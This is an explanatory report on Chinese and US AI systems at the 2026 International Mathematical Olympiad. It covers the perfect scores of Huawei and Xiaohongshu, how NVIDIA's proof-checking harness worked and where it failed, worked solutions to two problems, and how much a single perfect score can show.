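# Chinese AI Developers and the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad: What the Perfect Scores Show

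## The Olympiad, its AI entrants and the events of July 2026

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest in which school students from more than a hundred countries write proofs for six mathematical problems. It began in 1959, and Shanghai hosted the 67th edition in July 2026. Within days of the exams, two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced that their AI systems had scored 42 out of 42 on the same six problems. The Olympiad's own graders marked the systems' work, rather than the developers, experts hired by the developers or other AI models.

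Until then, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had achieved the best AI results at the Olympiad. The perfect scores therefore bear on how Chinese developers of reasoning models (language models trained to work through a problem at length before they answer) now compare with US laboratories. The scores also bear on how close these developers are to the frontier, the best performance that any AI system has reached at a given date.

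### How the contest works

Contestants must be under 20, and a country may send up to six. Each works alone for four and a half hours on each of two consecutive days, with Problems 1 to 3 on the first day and Problems 4 to 6 on the second. Each solution earns a whole number of points from 0 to 7, so the maximum score is 42. According to the Wikipedia article *International Mathematical Olympiad*, slightly fewer than half of the contestants receive a medal, and the cutoffs are set to give gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3.

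The cutoffs therefore change with the difficulty of the exam. The IMO's *Results* puts the gold cutoff at 29 points in 2024 and 35 in 2025. The British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026) gives the 2026 cutoffs as 29 for gold, 23 for silver and 16 for bronze. A "gold-medal" score reported for an AI system means only that its total reached that year's gold cutoff for students, so a score that earns gold one year may fall several points short in another.

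The students sat the 2026 papers on 15 and 16 July. A record 666 took part, from a record 117 countries, according to the Mathematical Association of America's report *Team USA Takes Second Place at 67th IMO* (2026). Seven scored 42, according to the news agency AFP's count from the official scoreboard, carried by The Standard of Hong Kong. Three of the seven were Chinese, two American and one British. China came first with 232 points out of a possible 252, and the United States came second. Only 39 students scored above the gold cutoff of 29, since the IMO's *Team Score Distribution* for Australia ranks a student with exactly 29 points 40th.

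Scores varied widely across the six problems. All eighteen members of the Chinese, British and Australian teams got full marks on Problem 1, but together they scored only 47 out of 126 on Problem 3 and 54 out of 126 on Problem 6. The IMO's *Team Score Distribution* for China shows that its team scored 35 of those points on Problem 3 and 36 on Problem 6. Apart from its one perfect scorer, the British team scored a single point on Problem 3. A human or AI entrant that scored below the maximum of 42 in 2026 most likely lost those points on Problem 3 or Problem 6.

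Problem 3 also shows why a correct answer earns little by itself. Two players, Liu Bang and Xiang Yu, share a stick of length 1. Liu marks up to n points on it, then Xiang marks up to n more, and the stick is cut at every mark. The players then take pieces in turn, Liu first. Contestants must find the greatest total length Liu can guarantee himself. The answer is 2/3 for one mark each and 4/7 for two, and a student who works out the small cases may well guess the correct general formula, 2ⁿ/(2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1). The student must still prove that Liu can always get that much, which he does by marking the stick in the ratio 1:2:4 and so on, and that Xiang can stop him from getting more, whatever marks Liu makes.

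Plausible arguments break down in the second half. In *IMO 2026 Solution Notes*, the Olympiad coach Evan Chen (2026) describes a common attempt in which Xiang repeatedly takes the two longest pieces and either halves the longer one or cuts from it a piece equal to the shorter. This procedure looks reasonable and agrees with the right formula, but a student who submits it has not proved that formula. Chen gives a stick of length 31, already cut into five pieces, on which all 32 ways of running the procedure leave Liu ahead by more than 1, although better cuts would have held his lead to 1 or less.

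Problems 1, 2 and 6 give the result to be proved, so all the marks are for the proof.

### Problem 1, worked through

Problem 1 of the IMO, which Luxembourg proposed, starts with 2026 integers on a blackboard, all greater than 1 and not necessarily different. In each move, Confucius picks two numbers m and n from different places, both greater than 1, and replaces them with gcd(m,n), their greatest common divisor, and lcm(m,n)/gcd(m,n), their least common multiple divided by that divisor. He continues for as long as he can. Contestants must prove (a) that, whatever he chooses, exactly one number M greater than 1 is left after finitely many moves, and (b) that M does not depend on his choices.

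For example, suppose the starting numbers are 4 and 16. Their greatest common divisor is 4 and their least common multiple is 16, so the next pair is 4 and 16/4 = 4. The greatest common divisor and least common multiple of 4 and 4 are both 4, so the next pair is 4 and 4/4 = 1. Only one number above 1 is left, so the play stops with M = 4.

| Board | Product of the board | Numbers above 1 | Product × count | Exponents of 2 | Gcd of the exponents |
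|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 16 | 64 | 2 | 128 | 2, 4 | 2 |
| 4, 4 | 16 | 2 | 32 | 2, 2 | 2 |
| 4, 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2, 0 | 2 |

Proving part (a) requires finding something that cannot keep changing forever. The two new numbers multiply to lcm(m,n), which equals mn divided by gcd(m,n). If m and n share a factor greater than 1, the product of the whole board therefore falls by at least half. If they share none, the product stays the same but a new 1 appears, as when 4 and 9 become 1 and 36. That 1 stays on the board because Confucius may only pick numbers above 1. Chen bases the proof on these two observations.

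The product of the numbers on the board can also be multiplied by the count of numbers above 1 to give a single quantity that falls at every move. If the two numbers chosen have a common factor above 1, the product falls and the count does not rise, and if they have none, the product stays the same and the count falls by one. Since the quantity is a positive whole number, it can fall only finitely many times, so the moves must end.

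So the play ends, but only when fewer than two numbers exceed 1. At least one number always exceeds 1, because every move leaves either a common divisor greater than 1 or, when the common divisor is 1, the product mn.

Part (b) instead needs a quantity that never changes. For any prime p, each number on the board has an exponent, which is the number of times p divides it. For p = 2, the numbers 4 and 16 have exponents 2 and 4, since 4 = 2² and 16 = 2⁴. If p has exponent x in m and y in n, with x no larger than y, then it has exponent x in their greatest common divisor and y in their least common multiple. Dividing the least common multiple by the greatest common divisor leaves exponent y − x, so a move turns the exponents x and y into x and y − x.

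Any whole number that divides both x and y also divides y − x, and any that divides both x and y − x also divides their sum, y. The pair x and y therefore has the same common divisors as the pair x and y − x, and so the same greatest one. The move leaves the other numbers on the board unchanged, so the greatest common divisor of all the exponents of p does not change. Euclid's method for finding greatest common divisors uses this same step, and Chen calls the whole problem a Euclidean algorithm with 2026 numbers.

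At the end, every number except M is 1, so p has exponent 0 in each of them. Zeros do not affect a greatest common divisor, so the exponent of p in M equals the greatest common divisor of all the exponents of p, which has not changed since the starting board. The same is true for every prime, so the starting board determines M.

A grader would first check the case of no common factor, because the claim that the product falls at every move is false for 4 and 9. The grader would also look for an explanation of why one number above 1 remains. In part (b), the marks should depend on stating the invariant (the quantity that moves do not change) for exponents, proving that a move preserves it, and using it to find M.

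A student who tried only 4 and 16 could easily infer the wrong rule, because the final number, 4, is also the greatest common divisor of the two starting numbers. The greatest common divisor of 4 and 8 is also 4, but the play ends at 2. Their exponents as powers of 2 are 2 and 3, which have a greatest common divisor of 1, so the final number is 2 to the power of 1.

### What an AI entrant consists of

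An AI system that enters such a contest usually consists of a model and a harness. The model is a neural network trained to produce text. The harness is a program that calls the model repeatedly, may give it tools, and has drafts checked, repaired and selected. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), who work at the US chip maker NVIDIA, describe one such harness in unusual detail in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*. NVIDIA also entered the 2026 contest.

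Their harness starts with 384 attempts at each problem, spread over three versions of one model. Two of those versions then act as verifiers, judging whether each proof is correct and where it fails. Each verifier judges every attempt eight times, and a proof passes only if all sixteen judgments give it the top score. If none passes, the harness sends up to sixteen of the best attempts back to the models with the verifiers' criticisms. This can go on for eight rounds. The Olympiad's graders may still find fault with a proof that the verifiers pass.

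All this takes computing power while the system is solving problems, which researchers call test-time compute to distinguish it from the computing used in training. NVIDIA's system generated about 707 million tokens, the word fragments models write in, to find the six proofs it submitted.

On the 2025 problems, a harness added a great deal to models' scores. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, by Huang and Yang, reports tests of three models that were then among the best: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, xAI's Grok-4 and OpenAI's GPT-5. When the researchers took the best of 32 answers from each model, the scores ranged from 21.4% for Grok-4 to 38.1% for GPT-5. With a harness that repeatedly checked and repaired answers, each model solved five of the six problems. A contest score therefore reflects both the model and its harness, and can be a poor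 guide to how the model would do without the harness.

NVIDIA's system writes its proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, as students do. Other systems, such as AxiomProver from the US startup Axiom Math, write in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. According to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026), researchers give AxiomProver a problem in plain language, the system translates it into Lean and works out a proof, and a separate checker goes through the steps. Nobody then has to rely on a verifier's opinion of the proof, although someone still has to make sure that the Lean statement means the same as the original problem. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that AxiomProver solved all twelve problems of the 2025 Putnam, a contest for US and Canadian undergraduates, eight of them within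 the exam time.

Developers also differ in what they release. An open-weight model has trained parameters, or weights, that anyone may download and run. Outsiders can test it directly, but they may be unable to repeat a contest result if the developer keeps the harness private.

### AI results in 2024 and 2025

Google DeepMind reached silver level in 2024 with two systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, which relied on formal checking of the kind Lean provides. They solved four of the six problems and finished one point below that year's gold cutoff of 29, but needed two to three days, according to The Standard. In 2025 systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five problems in ordinary prose and scored 35, exactly the gold cutoff. Google DeepMind quoted the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirming its score, while OpenAI announced its own score, as Dawn (2025) reported. Five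 students scored 42 that year. Mathematicians were shocked at how fast the programs had improved, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), but Olympiad problems are puzzles with known answers, and success with them would not necessarily carry over to research.

### The two companies and the announcements

Huawei, based in Shenzhen, makes telecommunications equipment, phones and AI chips. It entered an agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps by itself, under the name of its AI assistant, which is called Xiaoyi in Chinese and Celia in English. In *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌，AI智能体首次满分攻克国际数学奥赛*, the reporter 钟 (2026) describes the entrant as a system built specially for contests, not a general-purpose model, so the assistant on Huawei phones may not be able to match its result.

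Xiaohongshu, or RedNote in English, is a Shanghai company best known for its Instagram-style social app. Its AI laboratory, dots studio, develops the dots3 family of models. Richard Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, lists three sizes, the lightest called "note" and the two larger ones "jazz" and "aria". The system with the perfect score was called dots-note-3.0.

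In August the laboratory released a related model, dots3-note preview, which dots-studio's *dots3-note-prev* page describes as the first open-weight member of the family. Van Weelie (2026) points out in *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview* that the contest result came from a branch of that model running in a purpose-built harness, and that dots studio released neither the branch nor the harness with the preview.

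Both companies received the problems only after the students had finished. *Agent全球首次满分攻克IMO赛题，华为小艺数学推理能力新跃迁* (2026) reported Huawei's score on the portal China.com late on 21 July, and Richard Chen's report on Xiaohongshu followed on 22 July. Each article presented its company's result as a world first. US developers including Axiom Math and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, made announcements in the same weeks.

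| Date in 2026 | Developer | System |
|---|---|---|
| About 17 July | Axiom Math (US) | AxiomProver |
| 21 July | Huawei (China) | Xiaoyi (Celia) contest agent |
| 22 July | Xiaohongshu (China) | dots-note-3.0 |
| 24 July | Anthropic (US) | Claude Opus 5 |
| 14 August | Xiaohongshu (China) | dots3-note preview |

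## Entries marked by the Olympiad's own graders

Three companies have published 2026 scores from the Olympiad's own graders. The Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu each scored 42, and the US company NVIDIA scored 30, one point more than a student needed for gold. NVIDIA's paper also shows where the company's own checks disagreed with the official marks.

### Terms of entry

The Olympiad has no published category for AI. The IMO's *Regulations* (2025) cover teams of students invited by country and ban computers from the exam room, but contain nothing on AI systems. The 2026 terms for AI entries therefore have to be pieced together from the entrants' accounts.

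Huawei took part at the IMO's special invitation, according to *Agent全球首次满分攻克IMO赛题，华为小艺数学推理能力新跃迁*. ByteDance Seed (2025), the AI research team of TikTok's Chinese parent company, described its entry a year earlier in nearly the same words. NVIDIA says only that its system participated officially. It is unclear how the IMO chooses companies or whether it turns any away.

AFP reported in The Standard that the companies received the problems after the students had sat the exam and had to submit their solutions within a time limit. In NVIDIA's paper, Moshkov and colleagues refer to a deadline of 4.5 hours for each day's three problems, the same time the students had. If that deadline applied to every company, the IMO had become stricter since 2025, when ByteDance's system worked for three days and still received a certified score.

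Xiaohongshu told AFP that "any form of human intervention was strictly prohibited" during testing. Nothing suggests that anyone broke this rule, but there is no report of an observer watching any company's run. The lack of a reported observer matters because the problems were released late, and solutions can circulate online as soon as the students have finished.

NVIDIA received the problems from the organisers in LaTeX, the standard typesetting format for mathematics, and sent back proofs in ordinary prose. Its system had no internet access, external tools or formal proof checker. It is uncertain whether the IMO required these restrictions or NVIDIA chose them. 钟 says Huawei's agent can use software for symbolic computation and drawing geometric figures. If that is right, the entrants did not all work under the same restrictions.

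Other olympiads have been more explicit. The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence, for example, has published rules for a separate AI track (IOAI, 2026). Only representatives a company has registered in advance may submit results, and the organisers rank the models separately from the students. The model itself must also write a short technical report on each problem within 30 minutes of the end of each day, and the organisers publish all the reports afterwards. Similar rules at the IMO would have answered most of the questions above.

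### How the graders mark

The jury, which consists of the team leaders and a chair, approves a marking scheme for each problem before students sit the exam. Afterwards, a student's team leaders and the Olympiad's graders, called coordinators, assess each solution separately. Two coordinators then meet the leaders to agree on a score. If they cannot agree, the dispute goes to the coordinator in charge of that problem, then to the chief coordinator and finally to the jury.

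An AI system has no team leader to discuss its marks with the coordinators. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that coordinators marked its 2025 entry by the same criteria as student solutions, but that does not establish who, if anyone, argued for a company's proof when a coordinator had doubts.

Under the regulations, the leaders of the country that proposed a problem, rather than the host's coordinators, coordinate the host team's solutions to it. For the Chinese team in Shanghai, those leaders came from Luxembourg for Problem 1 and, according to the British Mathematical Olympiad's list, from Ukraine, Russia, Switzerland, Latvia and Taiwan for the other five. No published rule extends this safeguard to companies from the host country. There is no sign that anyone favoured Huawei or Xiaohongshu, but the safeguard would have been easy to apply to them too.

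Marks tend to be either high or low. Only one of the 36 marks the six British students received in 2026 was between 2 and 5. A nearly complete proof earns 6 or 7, while a promising attempt without the main idea usually earns 0 or 1. The same applies to AI entrants, and NVIDIA's system received low marks on two problems.

### The known results and the missing ones

The Olympiad's graders began officially marking AI entries in 2025, when Google DeepMind described itself as part of an "inaugural cohort". The table lists the officially marked scores companies have published since.

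| Year | Entrant | Country | Score | Points on Problems 1 to 6 | Gold cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Google DeepMind | US/UK | 35 | 7 on five problems | 35 |
| 2025 | ByteDance | China | 30 | 2, 7, 7, 7, 7, 0 | 35 |
| 2026 | Huawei | China | 42 | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 29 |
| 2026 | Xiaohongshu | China | 42 | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 29 |
| 2026 | NVIDIA | US | 30 | 7, 7, 1, 7, 7, 1 | 29 |

ByteDance and NVIDIA both scored 30, which was worth silver in 2025 and gold in 2026. NVIDIA's pattern of marks was common for a strong student. One British gold medallist had the same marks except for a 0 on Problem 3, and finished on 29.

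The best-known US laboratories are absent from the 2026 rows. Google DeepMind and ByteDance both entered in 2025, but neither has a known official score for 2026. OpenAI did not enter in 2025, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). In 2026 it was a top-tier sponsor of the association behind the Olympiad and gave the gold medallists a year of ChatGPT Pro, according to the IMO's *OpenAI to offer ChatGPT Pro for Gold medal and Mirzakhani award winners* (2026), but sponsorship is not evidence of an entry. Anthropic and Axiom Math reported 2026 results without official marks. It is unknown whether any of these companies declined an invitation, never received one, or entered without publishing a score.

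The IMO (2026) closed the event on 20 July with a statement that congratulated the students and thanked the coordinators but did not mention AI. By 24 July, the IMO (2026) had posted nothing about AI scores on its news page either, though it had reported there that two former contestants had just won Fields Medals.

This silence makes the list hard to interpret, because companies can choose whether to publish their scores. *a brief perspective from an imo coordinator* pointed out in 2025 that students have no such choice, and even a zero on one problem is published. The complaint also reached the committee that runs the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the programming counterpart of the IMO. Its *ic 2025 jul minutes* (2025) record a member's warning about the "immense backlash" over AI companies at the 2025 event, with lack of transparency among the main concerns. A company that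 scored 20 in 2026 would have had little reason to announce it. NVIDIA did publish its two single points, which is one reason to trust the rest of its account.

### How NVIDIA trained its system

NVIDIA started from Nemotron 3 Ultra, its own open-weight model with 550 billion parameters, and trained two specialists from it.

NVIDIA trained the first specialist on written examples, a method called supervised fine-tuning. It took 15,879 hard proof problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website for contest mathematics, and had another company's model write several proofs of each. When a proof failed, that model revised it up to three times in response to criticism. Models also assessed the proofs and then checked those assessments. After filtering, 414,890 examples remained, of which 57% were assessments of existing proofs and only 14% were first attempts at a proof.

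NVIDIA trained the second specialist with reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. It picked 9,597 problems that the original model could solve in one, two or three out of four tries, because a model learns nothing from a problem when all its attempts succeed or all fail and so earn the same reward. For each problem, the model wrote 16 proofs, a judge scored them, and the training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. Each training run used 1,088 of NVIDIA's GB200 chips.

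DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, wrote the example proofs. Another DeepSeek model judged which problems were of the right difficulty for the second specialist. The reward scheme and search procedure both follow those of a third, DeepSeekMath-V2. The only US system with a known official score in 2026 therefore relies substantially on Chinese models and published Chinese methods, so it is hard to treat simply as a US system when comparing the two countries.

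NVIDIA tested its choices on 30 practice problems worth 210 points, and a jury of three US models marked the proofs. In the first round of search, the original model scored 34 points from proofs that its own verifier accepted, and the first specialist scored 70. Over eight rounds, repeated checking and repair made up for much of what the original model lacked. It finished with 162 points, against 165 for the first specialist and 180 for the second. These totals count the best remaining proof for any problem where the verifier had accepted none.

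Combining the models helped more than running one of them more times. With 128 first-round attempts per problem, the second specialist's top-ranked proofs scored 135 points. Doubling the attempts raised the score to 139. When NVIDIA instead used about the same number of extra tokens to add 64 attempts by the first specialist, the score rose to 159, because each specialist could solve problems the other could not. The full system, with all three models, scored 188.

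### The contest run

In the contest, the models made their opening attempts at each problem under eight sets of instructions, including one to break the proof into smaller results first and another to look for counterexamples. Each later round of repairs produced 192 more attempts. After the search, the three models scored each surviving candidate from 0 to 7, sixteen times each, and NVIDIA submitted the one with the highest average.

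The cost varied enormously from problem to problem. A GPU-hour in the table is one chip running for one hour.

| Problem | Official points | Round of the submitted proof | Tokens until that proof was ready | GPU-hours until then | Tokens until the search stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1 | 5.57 million | 11.7 | 218 million |
| 2 | 7 | 2 | 227 million | 479.3 | 318 million |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 106 million | 240.9 | 641 million |
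| 4 | 7 | 1 | 20.4 million | 42.9 | 231 million |
| 5 | 7 | 1 | 36.4 million | 76.7 | 253 million |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 312 million | 612.9 | 650 million |
| Total | 30 | | 707 million | 1,464.4 | 2.31 billion |

After finding the proofs it submitted, the system finished the rounds already under way, and on Problems 3 and 6 it kept looking for better proofs until time ran out. The whole run took about 4,800 GPU-hours, an average of just over 500 chips running throughout both sessions.

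More contest time would probably not have helped much. The four proofs that earned full marks were ready within 76 minutes, and the two weak ones within 100. The remaining three hours or so brought no improvement.

NVIDIA let the search continue past the deadline, and after nearly eight and a half hours in total it produced a new proof of Problem 6. A panel of mathematicians gave the proof 4 points out of 7, but they did not have the official marking scheme, so the mark is only indicative. That mark would have raised the total to 33. The extra time did not improve the result on Problem 3.

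### Why the verifiers overrated two proofs

During the run, NVIDIA's verifiers scored the system at about 32 points in total. The four solved problems account for 28 of those, which leaves about 4 for Problems 3 and 6 together, where the official graders gave 2.

The verifiers had not fully approved either proof. Both searches ran to the deadline, so NVIDIA submitted the highest-ranked proofs it had. The verifiers overrated these proofs, rating them as substantial partial progress when the graders found almost none.

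Some of this may come from the grading scale. A verifier could award 0, 0.5 or 1, with 0.5 for a proof that was generally correct but had minor errors or omissions. On the Olympiad's scale, 0.5 becomes 3.5, a kind of mark that human graders seldom give. But NVIDIA later had the jury of US models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8) mark the proofs using the full range from 0 to 7, and the total was again about 32. Moshkov and colleagues conclude that the models share a blind spot. Neither group had the official solutions or marking schemes, which is plausibly part of the reason.

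A blind spot that verifiers share is worse than ordinary carelessness because adding votes does not remove it. If sixteen verifiers each had an independent, even chance of missing an error, all sixteen would miss it only once in 65,536 cases. NVIDIA's verifiers did much worse than that in a practice run. They unanimously accepted 25 proofs, of which the jury gave 23 full marks, one a 6 and one a 0. The proof that got 0 assumed a symmetry that does not hold, and a counterexample refutes its answer, but it had passed all sixteen judgments and eight more from the original model.

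NVIDIA deliberately set a strict standard for accepting proofs. If the verifiers accept a false proof, the search ends and the problem is lost, whereas a correct proof that they reject usually stays among the candidates. On a sample of 300 practice proofs, the unanimous panel accepted about 1% of the incorrect ones but rejected 81% of the correct ones. Requiring only fourteen favourable judgments out of sixteen raised the share of incorrect proofs accepted to 17%. The true error rates may be higher, since correctness was judged by the same jury of models that overrated the two contest proofs.

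Model markers and official graders agreed on the four problems that NVIDIA's system solved but disagreed on Problems 3 and 6, which decided who got 42. Developers or their models awarded themselves many of the 2026 scores, and those unofficial marks therefore deserve more caution on Problems 3 and 6 than on Problem 1.

### What an official score certifies

Official marking removes that doubt about the proofs, but it does not cover how a company obtained them. In 2025 the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, said the organisation "cannot validate the methods", including how much compute was used, whether humans were involved and whether anyone could reproduce the results. The mathematician Emily Riehl quotes him in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*.

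Dolinar's published comments on Huawei in 2026 contain no such warning, but they also claim very little. Dolinar congratulated the company because its "solutions" had achieved a perfect score "on the problems of" the 67th Olympiad. That describes only six written solutions. The claim that an AI agent won a gold medal comes from Huawei's own announcement. AFP's report on Xiaohongshu relies on the company's statement and includes no comparable quotation from Dolinar. As far as the entrants have described them, the 2026 arrangements gave the IMO no way to check what it could not check in 2025, so the caveat still applies.

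The phrase "officially graded" has been contentious. The blogger sragavan99 (2025), in *IMO 2025*, argued that some companies had only consulted a coordinator or two, which is very different from having proofs marked through channels that the Olympiad as a whole endorses. NVIDIA's paper is reassuring here because it states that official IMO graders marked every proof the company submitted.

Of the items on Dolinar's list, compute most affects a comparison with students. Riehl likens the usual method, in which a system writes many solutions and picks the best, to several students working separately and handing in only the strongest answer. NVIDIA's entry was more like several hundred students doing this. A company that submitted the same proofs would receive the same certificate whether it used ten times as much computing as NVIDIA or a tenth as much.

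The other large unknown is how much an entrant's score would vary between runs, since each IMO entrant gets only one official run. NVIDIA's entry in the 2026 informatics olympiad gives some idea of the variation. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) reports a live score of 535.4, ahead of the best student's 498.27. The researchers then ran a more general version of the system five times on the same tasks, and its scores ranged from 495.0, below the best student's, to 545.8, above the live entry's.

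### How much one perfect score can show

Scores are also capped at 42, so a perfect score does not show how much better a system might be. If a system solves each problem with the same probability p, independently of the others, it scores 42 with probability p⁶.

| Chance of solving each problem | Chance of scoring 42 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6% |
| 80% | 26% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 95% | 74% |
| 99% | 94% |

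A system that fails on one problem in ten still gets a perfect score more than half the time, though it is much less reliable than one that fails on one in a hundred. If the two systems seemed equally likely before the contest, a score of 42 would raise the chance that it came from the better one to only 64%. The odds would pass 20 to 1 only after six perfect scores in a row.

Real problems are not equally hard, which weakens the evidence further. Suppose that a strong system is certain to solve Problems 1, 2, 4 and 5, and has a 70% chance of solving each of Problems 3 and 6. If those two chances are independent, it scores 42 in 49% of runs. If they are linked, because a system that does well on one hard problem tends to do well on the other, the figure is higher.

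The unknown number of entrants also affects how strong this evidence is. If five companies had each entered a system that solves nine problems in ten, the chance of at least one perfect score would have been about 98%. Two perfect scores are better evidence than one, but how much better depends on how many other companies tried without reporting a result.

The 12-point gap between the Chinese systems and NVIDIA's is more informative. Luck could explain part of it. If two equally good systems each had an even chance on each of two hard problems, one would solve both and the other neither in one contest out of eight. But NVIDIA's system made hundreds of attempts at Problem 3, continued after the deadline and still got no further, which looks much more like a limit of the system than bad luck. Huawei and Xiaohongshu were clearly ahead of NVIDIA on these six problems. The official marks do not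 show how the two Chinese systems compare with those of Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic.

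## How the Chinese systems worked, as far as is known

The official marks cover only the proofs, so information about the methods behind the two perfect scores has to come from the companies. Huawei has named a few components of its system and little else. Xiaohongshu has outlined its approach and released a related model. Other Chinese developers have documented comparable systems much more thoroughly, and their papers give a better idea of what Chinese teams could do by mid-2026.

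### Huawei's account

Huawei's announcement of 21 July, *Agent全球首次满分攻克IMO赛题，华为小艺数学推理能力新跃迁*, is only a few sentences long. It attributes the result to progress in modelling complex problems, reasoning over long chains, coordinating tools and verifying strictly. It includes no proofs and does not name the underlying model or give the number of attempts or the amount of computing used.

A day later 钟 added that the agent turns a problem stated in words into a formal representation, works through many steps and goes back to check intermediate results. A "formal representation" could mean a statement in Lean or just a set of equations. 钟 mentions no proof checker and does not attribute the technical details to anyone at Huawei, so they are weak evidence.

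Huawei said more about its entry in the 2026 physics olympiad. 千龙网's *华为小艺在国际物理奥赛 IPhO 2026高分超出理论金牌线，展现硬核物理推理实力* (2026) reports that Xiaoyi scored 28.6 out of 30 on the theory paper. Xiaoyi read the diagrams and converted them into physical conditions, checked each step as it went, and backtracked when it found a contradiction. It also used symbolic computation for the algebra, where language models often make mistakes. The checking and symbolic computation match 钟's description of the mathematics agent, which makes that description somewhat more credible, though it is unclear whether the same system took both exams.

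Most physics problems end in a formula or a number, which symbolic computation can help confirm, but most Olympiad proofs can't be checked this way. Huawei has not explained how its agent decided that a proof was complete, the step where NVIDIA's system went wrong on Problems 3 and 6. Huawei plans to build the physics system's architecture into the Xiaoyi app over successive versions, so outsiders may eventually get to test some of it.

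### Xiaohongshu's contest system

The fullest account of dots-note-3.0 is 新浪科技's *AI首次拿下IMO官方满分金牌，背后藏着一套自我纠错机制* (2026). The system read the problems in their original LaTeX, reasoned in ordinary language and used the programming language Python to help with analysis. It did not use Lean. Its work went through three stages:

- **Proof:** the model tries different approaches and writes several candidate proofs.
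- **Verify:** it looks for missing conditions, jumps in logic and loose reasoning, and suggests improvements.
- **Refine:** it revises the faulty parts and combines the results of several rounds into one proof, which can then go back for more checking.

Xiaohongshu's team calls this loop "recursive self-critique" and considers it a precondition for recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system makes itself more capable. According to the team, the loop improved the proofs at the contest but did not change the model, so this was not recursive self-improvement.

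According to 凤凰网's *全球首个IMO满分AI，正在研究怎么帮你搞装修、办婚礼* (2026), the same model wrote and evaluated the proofs. NVIDIA's system had a broadly similar design but lost twelve points, so the general design cannot explain a score of 42. The explanation must be the model, the amount of searching, the quality of the checking or luck, and Xiaohongshu has given no figures for any of them. One known difference is that NVIDIA's system had no external tools. A system with Python can test a conjecture on thousands of small cases before trying to prove it, which could plausibly help with a problem like the stick game in Problem 3.

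Xiaohongshu has published its full proof of Problem 3. 汪千桐, a gold medallist at the Chinese Mathematical Olympiad, told 新浪科技 that students commonly turn the problem into a question about whether a graph is connected, whereas dots-note-3.0 used induction. In the system's proof, Liu cuts the stick into pieces that shrink by a constant factor. The proof then shows that Liu can never lose more than a fixed total length to Xiang's cuts.

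For example, if each player makes one mark, Liu marks the stick so that the pieces are 1/3 and 2/3 long. If Xiang cuts the longer piece, its larger part is at least 1/3. Liu takes that part, Xiang takes the untouched third, and Liu gets what is left, for a total of 2/3. If Xiang cuts the shorter piece, Liu takes the 2/3 piece. Either way, Liu loses at most 1/3. Induction extends the bound from each number of marks to the next, which gives a compact proof of this half of the problem.

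### What Xiaohongshu released

In July the company promised to open-source dots-note-3.0 "in the near future", Richard Chen reported. On 14 August it released dots3-note preview. Neither the company's announcement nor the press coverage explains how the released model differs from the branch used in the contest. The contest branch may have had further training on proofs, or it may have been another version from around the same time.

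dots studio describes the preview as a mixture-of-experts model with 280 billion parameters. Such a model is divided into many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them at a time. Each token passes through 8 of 256 experts and one that all tokens share, so only about 16 billion parameters are active. This makes the model relatively cheap to run for its size. It can take in up to 512,000 tokens at once, and its Apache 2.0 licence allows anyone to use and modify it, including commercially.

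Much of what someone would need to repeat the contest result is still missing.

| Part of the contest result | Publicly available? |
|---|---|
| Weights of dots3-note preview | Yes |
| Weights of the contest branch | No |
| Contest harness | No |
| The cycle of proving, verifying and refining | In outline |
| Number of attempts and computing used | No |
| Proof of Problem 3 | Yes |
| Full technical report on the preview | Promised for August, not out by 17 August |

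Van Weelie notes that dots studio promised the report within a week of the launch. The studio's page for the model lists the report as "coming soon".

Outsiders can still download the preview, build their own harness and try the six problems. If they scored below 42, they would not know whether the model or the harness was at fault. A score of 42 would show that the preview is capable enough, but not that it would have done as well in July, because it came out a month after the exam and its training data could have included solutions.

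A harness can also make a very large difference on the 2026 problems. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) compares models running in their developers' own coding agents with the same models in a harness called AutoFyn. GLM 5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored 20.7 points (bronze) in its developer's agent and 32.0 (gold) in AutoFyn. But no model below the frontier solved Problem 3 in any of eighteen runs. A harness makes better use of the approaches a model generates, but it may not help if the model never generates the right one.

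In a later test, described in *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026), Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got full marks on the 2026 problems with a publicly available harness. The Olympiad's graders did not mark this run, and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, ten times as many as dots3-note preview. Still, the result makes it more believable that a Chinese model in a good harness could solve all six problems.

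### How TEMPO trains a model

Xiaohongshu presented the preview with TEMPO (Test-time-scaled Value Estimation with Macro-step Policy Optimization), a form of reinforcement learning for tasks that take many hours. If a model works for thirty hours and then fails, the failure alone reveals little about which of its thousands of actions were mistakes.

凤凰网 and van Weelie describe the method in similar terms:

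1. The training program divides the long task into macro-steps, each made up of several rounds of interaction with the environment.
2. At the end of a macro-step, the model stops acting and becomes a critic of its own position.
3. As critic, it reasons at length and may use tools to estimate how much reward it can still expect from the rest of the task.
4. The training program uses this estimate to adjust the model before the task is over.

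Suppose success is worth 1 and failure 0, and the critic estimates the expected reward at 0.3 after the fourth macro-step and 0.6 after the fifth. In the textbook version of this idea, the fifth macro-step gets credit for the increase of 0.3, and training makes the actions taken in it more likely. If the estimate had instead fallen to 0.1, training would have made them less likely.

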